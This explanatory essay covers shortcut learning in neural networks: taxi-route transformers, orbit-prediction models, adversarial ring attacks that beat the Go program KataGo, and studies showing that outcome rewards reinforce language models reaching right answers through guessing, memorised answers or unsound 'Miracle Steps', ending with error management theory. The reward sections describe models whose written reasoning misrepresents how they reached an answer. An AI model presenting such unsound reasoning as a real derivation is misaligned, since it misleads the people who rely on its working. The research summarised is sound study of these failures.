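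One network learned from shortest routes. Given new pairs of places, it produced valid directions 99% of the time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A second learned from "noisy" shortest routes, for which the researchers varied street lengths to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks through the city. Each network's most likely next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time.

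Vafa and colleagues use a made-up game to show that choosing legal next moves is weak evidence of understanding. Players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random will still make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested the networks with detours. At each turn, with some fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination. The table gives the share of rides that remained valid.

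| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

A driver who knew the streets would cope with all of these. The networks trained on shortest routes had learned how efficient rides usually go, and a forced wrong turn put them in a situation that never comes up on such rides.

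Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map implied by each network's directions. Even the random-walk network's map had streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. To test whether occasional random errors could explain this, they added errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that none of the networks had come close to recovering the street map.

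That conclusion now looks wrong for the random-walk network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network's internal activity instead of the directions it gave. From that activity, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the network's internal record of the taxi's location, its next move was correct for the new location in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8% for random changes of the same kind.

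So the network had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the current one is weak, the pattern for another can override it and lead to an illegal turn. This happened mostly on long rides that were still far from their destination. These situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

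The networks trained on shortest routes did much worse on the same measure. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on exact shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on noisy routes. These figures may exaggerate the gap, because Vafa and colleagues identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time in both networks, though they used a different method and averaged over rides. But the detour results also suggest a deficit, so it is likely real.

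A shortcut and a sound method that sometimes fails can therefore cause similar mistakes, which matters when researchers judge language models by their answers. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

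This could mean that GPT-4 had no coherent picture of the seating, or that it had one and used it unreliably. Beckmann and colleagues found that a similar consistency score for the taxi network fell from 0.98 to 0.17 when they moved the destination further away, although the network still registered the correct intersection almost every time. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its score doesn't show how current models would do.

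### Orbits without Newton's laws

Kepler could predict planets' positions from the geometry of their orbits. Newton's laws explained the orbits and also solved problems that Kepler's geometry could not. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same advance.

They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to

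*m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. If the network had already learned something like this law, a small amount of further training should have been enough.

The network's predictions of force were poor. Vafa and colleagues took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each set. The program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three left out distance. The program did find the correct law every time when given predictions from a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions.

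The test is harsh in one respect. The formula includes the planet's mass, but that mass barely affects its orbit, so a list of positions contains little information about it. This cannot explain why distance was missing, since the positions show it directly. A stronger objection is that the test measures what the network learns easily from new examples. Like the taxi network, this network might contain useful information that the new training didn't use.

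Even so, the original task didn't require a law of gravity. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a regular path, and a network that could continue such paths had almost no loss left to reduce. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a different kind of network recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits, after its designers built his laws of motion into it.

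### The blind spot in Go

Reinforcement learning produces shortcuts too, and the best-studied case is in Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture an opponent's connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program with publicly available code, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human professional in normal play.

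Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, kept a copy of KataGo fixed and trained a second program to beat it. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers blocked this trick with a handwritten rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another attacker.

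The new attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. It then surrounded the ring and captured it, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. This worked in 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. It still worked in 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million. The attacker was otherwise weak and lost to amateurs. Human experts learned the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

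KataGo's developer suggested that its network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group was safe, and that the rule failed on larger groups. For example, the network might count a group's empty neighbouring points by passing totals from stone to stone. This works for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the totals come back round and the same points get counted again. Rings rarely decide games that KataGo plays against itself, so such a rule would lose very little reward. These positions also stay rare however long the training lasts, because an opponent with the same flaw won't exploit it.

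In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings to start 0.08% of its training games, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this version and against programs with two other defences.

| Program attacked | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
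|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, late 2023, trained on rings | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, late 2023, trained on rings | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attacks | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
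| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | the same fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| new program with a transformer network | new ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which did not involve rings, KataGo gave away two stones in a line of play that relied on capturing one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. That rule rarely affects the outcome of a game, so a network can ignore it and still win almost as many games.

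In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the attacker. Each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. But all nine attackers used rings, varying the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, yet KataGo had to learn to deal with each variation separately and never acquired the general idea of a ring.

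The defences helped, since attackers needed more training and one almost stopped winning when KataGo searched further ahead. But Tseng and colleagues always found an attack that beat the defended program at some level of play, often with a small fraction of the computing used for the defence.

The last row of the table concerns the network's design. KataGo and its rivals used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, so this design was an obvious possible cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong program with a transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly, and it had the same weakness. They concluded that self-play was the likely cause.

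Other evidence suggests that self-play is not the only cause. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. Using positions from 24 games that Wang and colleagues had published, they estimated the attack's chance of success at 70% against an ordinary convolutional network and 24% against a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer. The ordinary network was vulnerable although it had never played itself, perhaps because rings are rare in human games too. The hybrid's improvement is encouraging, but KataGo's history shows that recorded attacks are easier to resist than new ones.

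The problem apparently persists. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing in a deliberately messy way, even after giving them a head start of nine stones. His remarks, reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), came without a set of games to check. By September 2026, KataGo's public training run had moved to transformer networks. The earlier transformer result gives reason to doubt that this change alone will remove the weakness.

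### Whether varied data makes shortcuts stop paying

A shortcut helps a model in training only while it works on the training data. If enough of the training pictures show cows on beaches, a model that recognizes cows by the grass around them will often be wrong, and training will push it strongly away from relying on grass. More varied training data might therefore remove many shortcuts without anyone having to identify them.

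The logistic loss shows how much a few exceptions can do. Suppose that a model relies entirely on a shortcut that is wrong in a share *p* of the training cases. It minimises its loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 1 − *p*. The push towards a sound feature is then *p* on the cases where the shortcut works and 1 − *p* on the exceptions, so the average is

(1 − *p*) × *p* + *p* × (1 − *p*) = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

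When the shortcut fails in 10% of training cases, the average push on the model is 0.18, more than a third of its value at the start of training. The push falls to about 0.02 when the shortcut fails in 1% of cases, and to about 0.002 when it fails in 0.1%. Half of the push comes from the cases where the shortcut fails, however few they are. If the shortcut never fails, the push shrinks towards zero as the model grows more confident.

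The taxi networks provide a rough test of whether the amount of data or its variety matters more. The network trained on noisy shortest routes learned from 14 times as many tokens as the one trained on exact shortest routes and had about 17 times as many weights, but it handled detours no better. A network of the same size trained on random walks, with less than three times as many tokens as the noisy routes, handled them far better. Random walks reach each intersection from many directions and leave it in many ways, whereas efficient rides mostly repeat the same kinds of turn.

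Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed immediately when they forced unusual moves on it, while one trained on artificially generated games played almost perfectly whatever moves they forced. Skilled players avoid most legal positions, so their games leave large parts of the rules untested.

The random-walk network imitated its varied training data, so it tended to wander, sometimes passing its destination and looping back, while the network trained on shortest routes nearly always found the quickest way. Beckmann and colleagues reduced the wandering by adjusting a single direction in the random-walk network's internal activity, which suggests that a model can learn the whole map first and learn to drive efficiently afterwards.

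Geirhos and colleagues doubted that larger datasets would solve the problem, because even very large and varied ones share systematic biases that exist in the world. Cows spend most of their time on grass, and collecting a thousand times as many photographs leaves the proportion about the same. More data of the same kind therefore does not change *p* in the formula. Their evidence came mostly from image classifiers of the 2010s, which learned from much narrower data than today's language models do, but this part of their argument does not depend on dataset size.

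Go is harder to reconcile with the optimistic view, because the developers knew about the shortcut and deliberately added exceptions. Tseng and colleagues still thought that a large enough collection of attacks might work, since training KataGo to resist any one attack took little computing. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding attacks would help most. They also suggested training against a population of different opponents, which would be less likely to share a blind spot.

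Manhattan has a few thousand intersections, and random walks can cover nearly all of them. The number of possible ring positions in Go is vastly larger, and ordinary language allows even more variation. Human reasoning may similarly fail under conditions that people's ancestors never met. Even in Manhattan, the random-walk network lost track of its position on long rides far from their destination. Beckmann and colleagues expect that more training on such rides would help, but they discovered the gap only by tracing the network's mistakes after training.

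## Right answers reached by wrong steps

A model that recognises cows by the grass gives wrong answers when the grass is missing, so developers can expose the shortcut by testing it on pictures of cows without grass. A bad step that still leads to the right answer is harder to expose, because an outcome reward depends only on the final answer. For example, a model may divide both sides of an equation by *x* without checking whether *x* could be zero. On most problems this does no harm, and the reward for the right answer then also reinforces the unchecked division.

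### One score for every step

An outcome reward gives every step of a solution the same score, so some of the credit goes to wrong steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 1,000 solutions sampled from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. A language model judged each step. Half of the solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step. Across all the solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the 1,928 steps were wrong, and an outcome reward would have reinforced them. It would also have discouraged the right steps in solutions with wrong answers, which made up 49.9% of the 3,252 steps there.

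The same counts help explain why outcome rewards work. Those rewards would have reinforced 49% of the right steps but only 18% of the wrong ones, so wrong steps should become less common over many rollouts. However, these figures pool easy and hard problems, and easy problems produce both more right steps and more right answers. Training compares attempts at the same problem, where the gap between those percentages is probably smaller.

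### The task-advantage ratio

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out when rewarding a whole solution improves a given step in it. In their very simple model of reasoning, a solution has a fixed number of steps, and at each step the language model picks one operation from a fixed list. The operation determines what the language model writes next. A checker accepts or rejects the result, and training uses only the accepted attempts. Training can change how often the language model picks each operation at each step, but it can't change the operations or add new ones.

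They also assume that at least one sequence of operations always passes, that two operations never write the same thing, and that adjusting the choice at one step does not directly alter the choice at another. Their central quantity is the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = chance of passing when the model picks the operation / chance of passing when it picks something else

Each operation has a number that sets how likely the model is to pick it. Barzilai and colleagues proved that, on average, an update changes this number in proportion to

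P(picked | passed) × (1 − P(picked)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

If ρ is above 1, the last factor is positive and training reinforces the operation. If ρ is below 1, training suppresses it, and if ρ is exactly 1, the average change is zero. The product also has a simpler form:

P(picked | passed) − P(picked)

This is the operation's share of the passing attempts minus its share of all attempts. The operation's logical soundness matters only insofar as it affects whether attempts pass.

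### A missing check

Suppose a model solves equations by dividing by *x*, and half the time it first checks that *x* is not zero. It passes 98% of problems when it checks and 97% when it doesn't. The table compares this check with a step that determines the answer, again assuming the model takes the sound step half the time.

| Sound step | Passes with it | Passes without it | Ratio (ρ) | Average change |
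|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step that decides the answer | 98% | 20% | 4.9 | +0.33 |
| Checking that *x* is not zero | 98% | 97% | 1.01 | +0.0026 |
| The same check, when some solutions run out of space | 96% | 97% | 0.99 | −0.0026 |

Training still favours the check in the second row, but about 130 times more weakly than the decisive step. GRPO narrows this difference to about 25 times when groups are large, because it also learns from failures and divides by the spread of the rewards. If the model checks only 1% of the time, the pressure to check falls by a further factor of 25, because there are so few examples to reinforce.

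In the last row, the developers limit the length of a solution. Checking uses tokens, so some solutions hit the limit before they reach an answer, and the pass rate with checking falls to 96%. Training now reinforces the careless division about as strongly as it previously discouraged it. Raising the length limit could reverse this, even with the same problems and reward.

### When sound steps are sure to win

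Barzilai and colleagues proved that training succeeds if the correct operation at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed α above zero, and every other operation has a ratio below 1. These conditions must hold for the starting model and for any model at least as likely as the starting model to pick the correct operation at each step. The number of updates needed then grows no faster than about the square of the number of steps. It also grows in proportion to 1 + 1/α and is larger if the starting model rarely picks the correct operations.

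The factor 1 + 1/α is about 1.3 for the decisive step in the table and about 98 for the check. The theorem also guarantees only a high chance of passing. A model that never checks for zero passes 97% of these problems, so it could meet a 95% target without learning to check.

In some problems, partly correct reasoning gives almost no advantage. Suppose a model reads a row of bits and has to say whether a hidden selection of them contains an odd or even number of ones. It has to learn which bits are in the selection, and getting even one wrong reduces its answers to chance. If the model starts by choosing at random, α is 1/2^(*d* − 1) for *d* bits. That is 1 in 512 for 10 bits and about 1 in 540 million for 30, so training time grows exponentially with *d*.

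Barzilai and colleagues expect ordinary reasoning problems to be more favorable, because each mistake usually makes success less likely. For example, if every wrong step halves the chance of passing, α is at least 1 however long the solution is.

Training can also fail on a very easy problem if the starting model is weak. In one example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model has to write two more digits. The answer 11 always passes, 22 passes only if the prompt is 1, and every other answer fails.

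The model writes 1 with probability *p* at each step. If its first digit is 1, it passes only if the second is also 1, which has probability *p*. If its first digit is 2, it passes with probability (1 − *p*)/2. The ratio for starting with 1 is therefore above 1 only if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)/2, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than one third.

At a *p* of 0.4, starting with 1 passes 40% of the time and starting with 2 passes 30%, so training leads to the perfect solution. At 0.25, starting with 1 passes less often than starting with 2 (25% against 37.5%), because the model rarely follows the correct first step with the correct second step. Training then converges on writing 2 twice, which passes half the time, and more training does not help.

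Barzilai and colleagues did not measure the ratio in real language models, which do not choose from a fixed list of operations, and they leave open whether developers could estimate or control it. The ratio still gives a reason to expect some flaws to survive training, because a flaw that rarely changes the answer has a ratio close to 1.

### Six kinds of unsound success

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined these flaws in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, using an outcome reward, then collected its answers to four sets of competition and school mathematics problems. They call a right answer with unsound reasoning a false positive. Four people reviewed the solutions and sorted the false positives into six kinds.

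| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | dividing by *x* without checking that it is not zero, when it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | testing a pattern on 1, 2 and 3, then declaring it true for every number | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | writing the correct *x* = 1003 after several confused lines that do not lead to it | 21 |
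| Unverified assumptions | assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | finding −5 instead of 5, when the question asks only for the size of the number | 15 |

One solution contained three of these flaws. The problem was to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After trying two pairs that failed, the model produced the correct pair with no explanation, which was a Miracle Step. It tested the pair only for *n* = 1 and treated it as proved for all *n*. It also made an algebra mistake while trying to rule out other solutions, but the mistake did not affect the answer.

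The six kinds of false positive aren't equally serious. An irrelevant error may be a slip in an otherwise good argument, whereas a Miracle Step hides the lack of one. Mang and colleagues therefore looked for the source of Miracle Steps by making the model answer each problem without reasoning and collecting its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33–73% of problems, depending on the problem set. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for those with other kinds of false positive.

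Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised many of these answers in pretraining. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, because answers in one of the sets, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

But the model could have narrowed down the possibilities without remembering the answer. For a problem whose answer was 809, its candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like an estimate than a memory. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation. In either case, the model can reach the answer without the written steps, and training with an outcome reward reinforces this.

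They also tested leading models of the time on 32 especially difficult questions. The small model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always by unsound reasoning. The false positive rates were 4 out of 29 for GPT-5, 8 out of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 out of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 out of 25 for o4-mini. Larger models had the same problem, but these rates are weak evidence of how often it occurred in ordinary use, because the questions were chosen for causing it in the small model.

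### Rewarding the argument

If a grader penalizes a missing check directly, the model can learn from the mistake even when its final answer is right. Suppose the grader takes off 3 points out of 10 when the model divides by *x* without checking that *x* is nonzero. Each such mistake then lowers the reward by about 0.3 of the full amount, compared with an average of 0.01 when only the final answer is graded.

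Mang and colleagues built a reward of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, listing what a sound solution has to do, and graded sample solutions against it. They then trained a 4-billion-weight model to give similar grades from 0 to 10. They used its grades in place of the outcome reward and otherwise trained Qwen3-4B as before, on about 9,000 problems.

Verified Pass@1024 is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and sound reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, it rose from 26.7% with the outcome reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward, or from 8 to about 19 of the 30 problems. When only the answer had to be right, the scores were about 58% and 84%, so the rubric also helped the model reach right answers on more problems.

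Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Unverified assumptions fell less, from 213 to 167. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because the model wrote out more of its working and so had more chances to make a small mistake.

The main weakness of this experiment is that Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training grades and decided which final solutions were sound. People checked a sample of its verdicts and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. Even so, the study can't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of learning from a much stronger model. Also, 17.6% of the solutions graded 10 out of 10 were false positives. Designers would separately need to establish whether a judge can find the faulty step in a much longer task.

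A grade for the whole solution still applies equally to its good and bad steps. Xie and colleagues had a judge match each item in a rubric to the step it concerned, and rewarded or penalised only that step's tokens, on top of the usual outcome reward. Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 72.5% on six mathematics tests, compared with 69.0% when the rubric grade covered the whole solution and 67.3% with an improved version of GRPO that used only outcomes. On the 2025 AIME, 14 of 30 attempts had a right answer and no wrong steps, compared with 10 of 29 with whole-solution grading. The AIME comparison is too small to be worth much, but the six-test averages suggest that rewarding or penalising individual steps helps.

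### Evidence that outcome rewards improve the steps

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training on answers alone already favours sound reasoning. Let *c* be the share of a model's attempts at a problem that use sound reasoning. Let *s* be the chance that a sound attempt reaches the right answer, and *u* the chance that an unsound one does. Under GRPO with large groups, the average scores are

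sound attempt: (1 − *c*)(*s* − *u*) / σ

unsound attempt: −*c*(*s* − *u*) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 40% of attempts are sound, and sound attempts pass 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%, a sound attempt scores +0.72 on average and an unsound one −0.48. Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common whenever *s* is greater than *u*. Wen and colleagues assume that this is normally true, because pretraining teaches models which conclusions follow from which arguments. They accept that it can fail if a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers, in which case training could reinforce the bad reasoning.

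Wen and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning. Earlier researchers had found that, given enough attempts at each problem, a model without reinforcement learning catches up with its trained version and can overtake it. Wen and colleagues found the same when they counted right answers. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained version stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Many of the original model's right answers had come from bad reasoning.

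The advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets, and there was none on a set that included a lot of physics, which the model had not practised. Wen and colleagues had a language model with 8 billion weights judge the reasoning in each solution several times, and they examined some of the hardest cases themselves.

When the training was repeated to follow its progress, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the earliest steps and kept rising, on both easy and hard questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

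*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) supports the same conclusion on a different task, calculating probabilities from causal relationships. It reports that outcome rewards reduced mistakes in deriving probabilities, copying numbers and doing arithmetic, generally by more than fine-tuning on worked solutions did.

### Whether the two results conflict

Mang and colleagues found many false positives in a model that had finished training on outcomes. Wen and colleagues found that such training reduces the share of right answers that are false positives. Both findings can be true, because the share can fall a long way and still be large at the end. Mang and colleagues also found that a rubric reward did better than an outcome reward, but this does not mean that the outcome reward had made the reasoning worse.

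The two theories also agree, because Wen and colleagues' condition that *s* is greater than *u* is the task-advantage condition applied to a whole solution instead of a single step. Particular flaws can still survive or even spread when this condition holds. For example, unsound solutions might pass only 30% of the time overall because most of them contain serious mistakes, while those whose only fault is a careless division pass 97% of the time. Training would then raise the share of sound solutions but do almost nothing to remove the careless division.

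The pressure also disappears on problems the model always gets right, because GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from. This probably explains some of the flawed reasoning that remained on Wen and colleagues' easy questions. *FAPO* (2025) describes a related change during training, in which right answers with flawed reasoning help a model improve quickly at first but later hold it back by reinforcing unreliable habits.

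Results also differ between problems. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. During training, the models found the right answer to some of these problems at least once and were rewarded for it. At the end, they still solved roughly half of those problems less than 10% of the time.

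A language model graded the reasoning behind correct answers. The reasoning improved a lot on problems that the model being trained learned to solve, and stayed poor on the others. In one case, a model had to find the volume of a solid. It described the solid as a flat square with an area of 256, multiplied this by an irrelevant 1/8, and got the correct answer, 32. Reinforcing that solution teaches the model nothing that would help it find the volume of another solid.

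Chen and colleagues gave the models additional successful attempts to learn from and had them practice on similar problems, but neither helped much. The weight changes needed for these problems had little in common with those needed for other problems. This suggests that outcome rewards improve reasoning mainly when the same sound method earns reward on many problems. However, the largest of these models had only 3 billion weights.

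Sometimes a model's answer depends little on the steps it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on 40 puzzle tasks. They cut its reasoning short at different points and measured how much this changed the probability it gave to its answer. After training, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks. It reliably depended more on the reasoning only in tasks where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points.

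On tasks where reasoning barely mattered, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one that reasoned first. If the answer would be the same whatever the model wrote first, every step has a task-advantage ratio of 1, and an outcome reward gives no incentive for better or worse steps. Yu and colleagues could correct this by fine-tuning on a few good examples beforehand or adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer.

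A model may also write better steps while the underlying flaw remains. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that outcome rewards improve arithmetic by changing which outputs a model tends to produce, without changing how it represents reasoning errors internally. This conclusion is relevant to a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

### False positives in models of 2026

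Two studies have looked for the same problem in more recent models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models gave 154 right answers, but 24 of those solutions (16%) contained a false step.

Physicists and language models searched for errors separately, and the lead author settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed each label. A false step meant any false claim about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the earlier reasoning, so the 16% includes some mistakes that had no effect on the answer.

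In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) counted right answers that a model reached by guessing, searching or checking a remembered answer when the problem called for a derivation. They collected 3,528 solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from 11 models, and a panel of language models classified the solutions.

| Model | Right answers reached by such a shortcut |
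|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.9% |
| GPT-4.1 (from 2025) | 44.1% |

Some of these shortcuts are not reasoning flaws. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated that they were close to 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as an invalid shortcut. The model did avoid the method that the question was meant to test, but its answer was fully justified, because every whole number has only one set of prime factors and so any primes with the right product must be the correct ones.

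The panel also misjudged many individual solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they had approved. These errors largely cancelled out overall, and the panel found shortcuts in 32% of the solutions, compared with the experts' 35%. The percentages for single models are rough estimates.

Shortcuts were much more common on difficult problems. They appeared in 2.2% of all solutions for easy problems, 28% for competition problems and 37% for questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This fits the weak-model example of Barzilai and colleagues, in which a sound first step has little value to a model that can't finish the solution.

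Newer versions of a model usually relied less on shortcuts. The share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 50% in GPT-5.1 to 37% in GPT-5.4, and from 21% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the Claude Opus series, it fell from 50% in version 4.5 to 20% in version 4.7 but rose to 35% in version 4.8. A different judge assessed each series, so comparisons between companies are unreliable. The studies tested finished models without varying how they were trained, so they can't show how much of the change came from rewards.

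Ren and colleagues then told three models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to say that they could not solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest instructions, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22% to 7%, and the share of right answers fell from 42% to 33%. The share of right answers without shortcuts also fell slightly, from 35% to 31%, and the models declined to answer 23% of the problems.

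On mathematics competition problems, which were easier, one version of the instructions raised the share of right answers without shortcuts from 52% to 56%. The models apparently had a sound method for some of those problems but had been using a shortcut instead. On the hardest questions they mostly had no sound method, and a reward for good reasoning can only reinforce sound solutions that a model sometimes produces.

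## Errors that fitness and reward favour

A careless step can remain after training if it barely lowers the score. Other errors raise the score, so selection makes them more common. An animal that runs from every rustle in the grass is usually wrong, yet it may leave more offspring than one that waits to be sure. Similarly, a language model can get more reward for guessing than for answering "I don't know".

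### When a false alarm is the cheaper mistake

Suppose that a rustle has a probability *p* of coming from a predator. Running from nothing costs the animal C_false in lost time and food, and staying when a predator is there costs it C_miss. The expected cost of running is (1 − *p*) × C_false, and the expected cost of staying is *p* × C_miss. Running is therefore better when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

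If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose it hears 1,000 rustles and predators cause 2% of them. Staying every time does 20 × 100 = 2,000 units of harm. Running every time does 980 units, one for each false alarm, which is less than half as much even though the animal is wrong 98% of the time.

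Martie Haselton and David Buss called this idea error management theory in 2000. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) used it to explain many human biases, from misjudging when an approaching object will arrive to misreading other people. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) give the example that people sometimes mistake a stick for a snake, which is harmless, but rarely make the opposite mistake, which can be deadly.

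Haselton and Buss (2003) conclude that finding a bias in a mind does not show that the mind is badly designed. A habit of mistaking sticks for snakes is still a reasoning flaw, but it raises expected fitness.

Some of the best evidence comes from studies of hearing. People tend to judge that an approaching sound will reach them sooner than it does, which leaves them extra time to get out of the way. In 2012 John Neuhoff and colleagues reported that people in worse physical condition left a larger margin. The theory predicts this if slower people need more time to escape, but fit and unfit people also differ in other ways. Rats are similarly cautious about food. John Garcia found in the 1950s that rats avoided a sweet taste after radiation had made them ill, though the taste had not caused the illness. Giving up one safe food usually harms a rat less than eating a poison twice.

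The evidence about courtship is weaker. Haselton and Buss predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest, because missed opportunities reduced the number of offspring men's ancestors had more than rejections did. Men do overestimate it on average. But in a 2020 study of speed dating, Anthony Lee and colleagues found that the pattern could be explained by men's tendency to project their own interest onto women, together with differences in openness to casual sex. An error in the predicted direction can have another cause, and nobody can measure how much each kind of mistake reduced the number of offspring people's ancestors had.

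### Cautious action without a false belief

The threshold formula determines when to act, and an animal can follow it while holding accurate beliefs. Similarly, people who buy fire insurance usually know that a fire is unlikely, but they buy it because a fire would ruin them.

McKay and Efferson's (2010) criticism of error management theory centres on the difference between biased behaviour and biased belief. They point out that ordinary decision theory already explains biased behaviour. The new claim in error management theory is that natural selection favours false beliefs because they produce useful caution. That claim requires the extra assumption that something prevents the mind from forming accurate probabilities and acting on them.

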